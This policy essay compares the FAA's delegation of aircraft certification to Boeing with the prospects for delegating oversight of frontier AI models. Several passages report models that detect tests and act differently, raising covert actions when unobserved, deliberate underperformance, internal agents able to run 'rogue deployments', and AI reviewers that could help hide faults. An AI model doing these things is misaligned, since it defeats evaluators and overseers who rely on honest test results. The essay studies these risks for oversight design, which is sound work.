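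In 2019, by its own account, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to declare new 737 MAX aircraft safe. Government inspectors were therefore issuing the airworthiness certificates when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory in 2023, and their final check did not catch the missing bolts. This makes it hard to count the accident as another failure of delegation, although some reporting gives that impression. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), for example, includes Boeing's loss of authority among the consequences of the accident.

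Inspectors could have missed the mistake without being careless, because cabin lining covered the plug by the time the aircraft was complete. The mistake needed to be caught on the assembly line, where workers closed the plug without recording the work. The accident is a reason not to rely on a final inspection, whoever carries it out.

The missing bolts are weaker evidence about the delegation of design work. The approved design included them, and one aircraft did not match it, so changing how unit members make compliance findings would not have put the bolts back. MCAS was a dangerous part of the design itself, and a perfect assembly line would still have built it into every 737 MAX. The bolts do bear indirectly on design delegation, because the FAA delegates design findings partly based on its confidence in the company, and it has less reason for that confidence when a manufacturer loses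 track of repairs on its own assembly line.

The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 new 737 MAXs a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

### How Boeing regained its authority over finished aircraft

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, while the model was returning to service after the crashes. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. The agency took back the inspection of finished aircraft, but Boeing's unit members continued to make findings about new designs, even though the MAX's design had caused the crashes.

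On 29 September 2025 Boeing regained part of this authority. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s in alternating weeks, which would free government inspectors to spend more time watching the aircraft being built. In February 2026 the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said that Boeing was making significant progress but had more to do before it could take full responsibility for the final checks, according to Bloomberg (2026). On 17 July the FAA announced that it would return the authority for all 737 MAXs and 787s from 20 July.

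The agency based the decision on eight months in which it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from Boeing's inspectors and its own. In its announcement, the FAA did not define these findings, give the number of aircraft or faults, or explain how it had made the comparison. "Findings" presumably means faults that the inspectors recorded on finished aircraft. If so, the comparison shows that the two groups recorded similar problems at similar rates, but not how many problems both groups missed.

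Alternating weeks were also a poor way to compare inspectors. The FAA had published the arrangement in advance, so Boeing's inspectors knew which weeks were theirs. The September announcement did not mention a comparison, but the inspectors could easily have guessed that the FAA would make one and taken extra care. Boeing also has some influence over when an aircraft is ready for its final inspection. Unless the FAA controlled for this, an aircraft with problems could have moved from one side's week to the other's, by accident or on purpose.

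Rare faults are a further difficulty. Suppose Boeing finished 40 737 MAXs a month for eight months, or 320 in all, and that one aircraft in 500 had a fault as dangerous as the missing bolts. The chance that none of the 320 had such a fault would be

(499/500)³²⁰ ≈ 0.53.

In this example, it is slightly more likely than not that neither side would have had a dangerous fault to find. Both could have excellent records without anyone learning how well they detect the faults that matter most.

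Repeat inspections would have been more informative. The FAA could have rechecked, without warning, a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing's inspectors had passed, as the researchers in Gujarat did with factory chimneys. The agency may have done something like this during its normal surveillance, but it cited no such results when it announced its decision.

The better argument for handing the final inspection to Boeing is that it frees FAA inspectors' time. The FAA says its staff can now concentrate on finding problems earlier in manufacturing, where someone could have seen that the door plug had no bolts. An hour spent inspecting the assembly line may well prevent more accidents than an hour spent examining a finished aircraft. That would justify the decision even if Boeing's inspectors were slightly worse at the final inspection.

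The comparison offers almost no evidence about design delegation, because a company could agree with the FAA on every finished aircraft and still be too lenient about its own designs. Competent inspectors will usually agree on whether a bolt is missing, but engineers can disagree in good faith about whether pilots will react in time to a fault, so an employer's wishes can more easily influence their answer.

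### New designs since the Act

The FAA has also continued to trust Boeing with design work. In May 2025, fifteen months after the expert panel's report, it renewed the company's ODA for three years from 1 June. The agency mentioned the renewal in statements in September 2025 and July 2026, but neither time did it mention special conditions. Broderick's *Boeing’s Delegation Renewals Come With Homework From FAA* describes a "short-leash extension" of Boeing's authority that came with tasks for the company, but the article is undated and may concern another renewal. A fixed term at least obliges the FAA to review the whole arrangement again, whereas it can indefinitely put off a decision to suspend a working authorisation.

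In June 2026 the FAA proposed changing the design standards themselves. The proposal would reduce the number of exemptions and special conditions that a new airliner needs, and bring some American requirements closer to European ones (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). It would write frequently used approvals into the general standards (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). The FAA expects the changes to lower costs and speed up certification without reducing safety. It later extended the public comment period.

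None of these accounts mentions a change in who makes compliance findings. The proposal could still affect delegation, because only the FAA writes special conditions, and writing one makes its specialists study the feature. If manufacturers have used the same technology for twenty years, the agency gains little by writing the same condition again and could spend the time on something new. The risk is that, under a general standard, the FAA would have one less chance to notice when a feature that looks familiar has changed, as MCAS did.

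The certification of the 737 MAX 7, a smaller version of the aircraft, comes closest to testing the reforms on a design. The FAA approved it on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The agency required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system that prevents the engine inlet from overheating. It also stated that it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). The agency had delegated or misunderstood this kind of work on the first MAX, so the statement is good evidence that it can take such work back when it decides to.

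It is weaker evidence that the reformed system works in ordinary conditions. The FAA was describing its own performance, and it did not disclose how many findings Boeing's unit members made or whether they objected to anything. The agency also had a strong reason to be thorough, since no regulator would want to approve another 737 MAX with a fault in its flight controls. Boeing had hoped for certification in 2022, and few manufacturers could wait as long for every new model.

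A harder test would be a project that attracts little public attention, in which a manufacturer describes a new system as a small addition to an old one. The FAA would have to recognise that the system was new, with only its usual number of engineers and a deadline approaching. The Act would require the manufacturer to disclose more about the system than Boeing disclosed about MCAS, and it would let a worried unit member call an FAA adviser. That engineer would still have to decide whether to call, knowing that the manufacturer sets his or her salary.

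## Whether the conditions that delegation needs exist for frontier AI

If a worried engineer never calls the FAA, the agency still has other ways to catch a bad finding. The requirements are written down, and there are accepted methods for showing that a design meets them. An approved design stays the same until the manufacturer applies to change it. The FAA can repeat some of the work itself, independent investigators publicly examine accidents, and foreign regulators review the same aircraft.

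The FAA certified the 737 MAX with a flaw in MCAS even though all five safeguards existed, so they are a minimum, not a guarantee. Frontier AI has them only in part, if at all.

### Requirements that a reviewer can check

Aviation software shows how precise a requirement can be. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software, engineers working on the most critical systems must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. As Christo Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, code that serves no requirement counts as a fault even if it works. The evidence must also pass review by someone other than the person who produced it. A unit member therefore has something definite to check, and an FAA engineer can check it again.

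This kind of tracing can't show that the requirements themselves are sensible. The MCAS code could have passed if it met the requirements Boeing's engineers had set, even though those requirements were dangerous.

Nobody can trace an AI model's behaviour in the same way, because it comes from training and no engineer writes a particular part of the model to meet a particular requirement. The same model may also give different answers to the same question. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study that called the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Aviation has this difficulty with its own AI systems, and a European standards body aims to finish the first dedicated standard for them in December 2026.

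There is no agreed test for the gravest risks of frontier models. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. She found no agreed way to evaluate loss of control over an AI system or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons lack agreed methods. The proposal also attached legal duties to "severe risk" without defining the term, and left CAISI to develop the missing methods later with the companies it would evaluate.

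Anthropic has written one threshold precisely enough for outsiders to try applying it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold is met if the company's models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

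The measurements do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Infobae reports that METR, using Anthropic's own index of capabilities, found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it counted models that the company had not yet released. A delegate who had to decide could defend either answer, and an official who disagreed could not prove the delegate wrong.

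### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure has become less precise as models have improved. METR gives a model tasks that people have also done, and estimates how long a task takes people when the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few long tasks.

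In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. This should help for a while. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, still describes the abilities that matter most for automating AI research as "getting harder to measure".

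The trend across models is more reliable than the result for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated time for models' task length to double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the result for an individual model could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 12 hours could therefore become anything from about 5 to 28. A good trend is useful for forecasting, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs to know about that model.

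The choice of tasks can make an even larger difference. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates from benchmarks with Google's and OpenAI's records of real work. It finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, models can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because people who know a company's systems work faster than the programmers METR timed. A rule that set a limit in hours would have to specify which workers' times to use, because the same model could pass with one group's times and fail with another's.

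### Models that can tell when they are in a test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, whereas a wing bends by the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning included speculation that they were in a test.

In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited this reasoning to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They measured the rate of covert actions, in which the model hides or distorts relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. If the model without those passages is closer to the model in everyday use, an ordinary test would have missed almost half of the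 covert actions.

Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the written reasoning. A company employee with access to those internal states could notice the difference, but an official who received only the test results would miss it and have no reason to suspect that the employee's finding was wrong.

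### Changes that come faster than the review

Aviation has detailed rules about when an approval lapses. Zietsman describes those in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification. If a tool and its environment stay the same, its approval holds. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must work out which parts of the old approval still apply and renew the rest. A small change can require a new approval if it affects what the tool's results are supposed to prove.

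Under these rules, an approval lapses unless the applicant can justify keeping it. A similar rule for aircraft systems would have made Boeing show that its old safety analysis of MCAS still held after the low-speed redesign.

AI developers replace their models too quickly for a slow review. In May 2026 Apollo Research described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as recent models. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, and METR was reporting results for Opus 5.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, the FAA's shortest surveillance window, one year, would cover nearly five generations of a model. Developers also give existing models new tools, instructions and information sources, and any of these changes can make old test results misleading.

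METR already has trouble keeping up with new models, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may force it to measure some models late and skip others.

METR has also tried something close to aviation's approach to changes. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether the model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5, which it had already studied, instead of starting from scratch. It also extended its assessment to cover risks over the next six months, provided the trend did not break. This is a sensible way to make one review cover several small changes, but the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is the kind of break that could end such an assessment early.

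### Repeating a sample of the work

If the FAA doubts a burn test on a cabin material, its staff can burn another piece. To repeat a test on a frontier model, an official needs the model, a lot of computing power and often access to the model's internal workings. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a company's internal evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo does outside evaluations for a living and would gain from this change. The o3 experiment still supports its case, because it required the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

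AI companies currently decide how much outsiders see. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts such arrangements with the rigorous independence standards for bank examiners.

The job of supervising delegates would probably fall to CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, which both test frontier models for their governments. Developers work with them voluntarily, and neither institute can stop a release. They also don't issue approvals, so they have no legal decision to delegate to a company's employees. A legislature would first have to create the power to issue approvals.

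OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them. The government has knowledge that the companies lack, such as classified intelligence about weapons, but she thinks that using it to test models would take security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in a usable form.

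CAISI's position weakened in 2026. Chris Fall and Paul Christiano left, and by November Christiano was on OpenAI's board. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal year 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The bill as introduced gives most of the work to a new office in the Commerce Department but authorises no money for it.

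Even $100 million a year would be modest beside what developers spend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports its researchers' use of AI agents in October, valued at list prices. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the higher rate, 17 researchers would use about $98 million worth over 250 working days. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and a reviewer need not match a developer's spending. But officials who wanted to repeat a large experiment would soon reach the limits of such a budget.

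The staff needed can be estimated from METR's study of Anthropic, which took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. Doing this every quarter at five companies would take

4 × 5 × 44 = 880 person-weeks a year,

or about 20 people who each work 44 weeks. Ten questions of similar difficulty would take 200 people, which fits Stein and colleagues' rough estimate of hundreds of public employees. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute could properly supervise delegates under its present arrangements. More staff would help, but both would also need a legal right to the companies' models and records.

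**What happens to the multiplier.** Delegation would reduce these staff numbers only if officials could trust most findings without repeating the work. Suppose they could not, and the supervision ratio rose to 0.7. By the earlier formula, a government that delegated 90 per cent of its reviews would cover

1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 1/0.73 ≈ 1.4

times as many findings as it could alone. Ten officials would do the work of 14. With a ratio of 0.1, as in the more favourable aviation example, they would do the work of 53.

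The number of faults they caught might even fall. Suppose company reviewers catch half as many faults as officials would, and supervision adds nothing. The faults caught, relative to what the officials would catch with the same hours on their own, would be

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)/0.73 ≈ 0.75.

Supervision as thorough as this ought to catch something, though. If it caught 70 per cent of what the company's reviewers missed, the share caught in delegated work would rise from 0.5 to 0.85, and the result would be

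(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.85)/0.73 ≈ 1.2.

The 0.7 is an assumption, and regulators can lower such a ratio with a well-tried method, repeating a random sample of the findings. An official who repeats one finding in ten spends about a tenth of the time that a full review would take, and every reviewer has to expect a check. Random checks worked for factory chimneys in Gujarat because many sites needed the same measurement. But a frontier developer releases only a few models a year, and the hardest questions about each may be new. A correct finding about one model's ability to write malware is little evidence of whether the next model hides its mistakes.

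### Failures that begin inside the company

A manufacturer cannot hide an airliner crash. Investigators independent of both the company and the regulator examine the wreckage and the paperwork and publish what they find, so an engineer who approves a dangerous design has to expect that someone may later read the file.

Serious AI incidents have begun in training, testing and internal use, when there was no release to approve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

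The Hugging Face breach began in a test and would have been hard to keep quiet because the victim was another company. OpenAI's own research systems were breached on 19 July 2026, during an evaluation called ExploitGym, according to a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) that links to OpenAI's report. That breach had no outside victim, so the public might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not published the report.

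Delegates inside a company would have an advantage here, since they would be present long before release. But the FAA's system is organised around approving a finished design. Copying it would produce a careful check at release but might leave the riskier months beforehand unchecked, unless the delegates also had authority over training and internal use.

Their mistakes would also be less likely to be discovered. Congress and law enforcement can demand a company's records, but no permanent American body investigates AI incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Outsiders who rely on a company's cooperation may have to accept its terms, including redactions like those in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

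### A second regulator

China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. Foreign regulators can act on a danger that the FAA's managers have played down, and their staff don't work for Boeing. They make it harder for one regulator's mistake to last, but they don't reliably catch hidden flaws, since all three had let the MAX fly before grounding it.

AI developers also answer to several authorities. Apollo Research explains that a code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, including for loss of control, and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI. According to Khan, the American and European schemes do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. One authority's result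 may therefore be of little use to another.

These schemes also mostly require developers to test their own models, or to describe their safeguards and show that they follow them. Two regulators may therefore read the same company's account of the same tests. The UK institute comes closer to providing a second, independent check because it tests models itself, but a developer that has agreed to this voluntarily can withdraw.

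OpenAI's proposal would have federal law override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that Congress could do this before CAISI had working methods to replace them. Some of the regulators that developers have now would then stop overseeing frontier safety before CAISI was ready to take over.

### AI models as the delegates

If supervision takes too long, governments or companies might use AI models to review instead. A model can read thousands of test records overnight, and the company can't pressure it by threatening its pay. But the company may have trained both the reviewer and the model under review, using similar data and methods.

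An index that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows the difficulty. It put the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings, so the same company built the models that did the work and the models that judged it. The ratings may be accurate, but if Claude tends to overrate work like its own, the index would be too high and nothing in it would reveal the error.

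People are not always better than AI models at judging their own work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, while employees can make many different ones.

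Suppose a model misses one dangerous fault in five. If a second reviewer also misses one in five, but for unrelated reasons, the share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, the share is still 0.2, and adding more copies would not change it. A model from another developer would probably do better, but it may have learned from much of the same text. The worst case is a model that hides its faults and a reviewer that has the same tendency and helps hide them.

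Current models also do better at routine work than at the judgement a reviewer needs. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff score them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but neither describes a reviewer that a government could leave unsupervised. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

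OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how easy failures are to recognise. A person has to recheck all of the monitoring unless something shows which fifth of it went wrong. When failures are obvious, the person can check only those, so the supervision ratio is low even if the agent often fails.

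### Narrow checks that officials can repeat

The conditions for delegation may already be good enough for review work that has definite answers. Security checks are the clearest example. A company reviewer or an AI agent could check who can copy a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), look for gaps in the monitoring logs, or confirm that the company released the version it had tested. For the last check, an official can compute digital fingerprints of the tested file and the released file and compare them. If the company has changed the file, the fingerprints will differ, which shows that the old test result no longer applies.

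Such checks would still have no standing body to investigate failures, and often no second regulator. These gaps matter less when an official can repeat the check cheaply and expect the same answer.

Zietsman similarly argues that even if nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a requirement, a reviewer can check whether a company's safety rules specify, for each promise, what evidence would support it and when it would lapse. He reports that 37 per cent of the AI governance documents in a companion study fell below a threshold for structural quality. He is promoting his own framework for writing such documents, so that percentage partly reflects his idea of quality.

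Narrow delegation can save as much official time as a much broader kind. If checks like these make up 30 per cent of the review hours, and supervising them takes a tenth of the time needed to do them, the multiplier is

1/(1 − 0.3 × 0.9) = 1/0.73 ≈ 1.4.

Delegating that 30 per cent would bring the same gain as delegating 90 per cent of the work at a supervision ratio of 0.7, and officials would do the other 70 per cent themselves. A company employee could reliably report that a system's access controls were switched on, but government staff would still have to judge whether those controls could hold back an agent as capable as the one that broke into Hugging Face.
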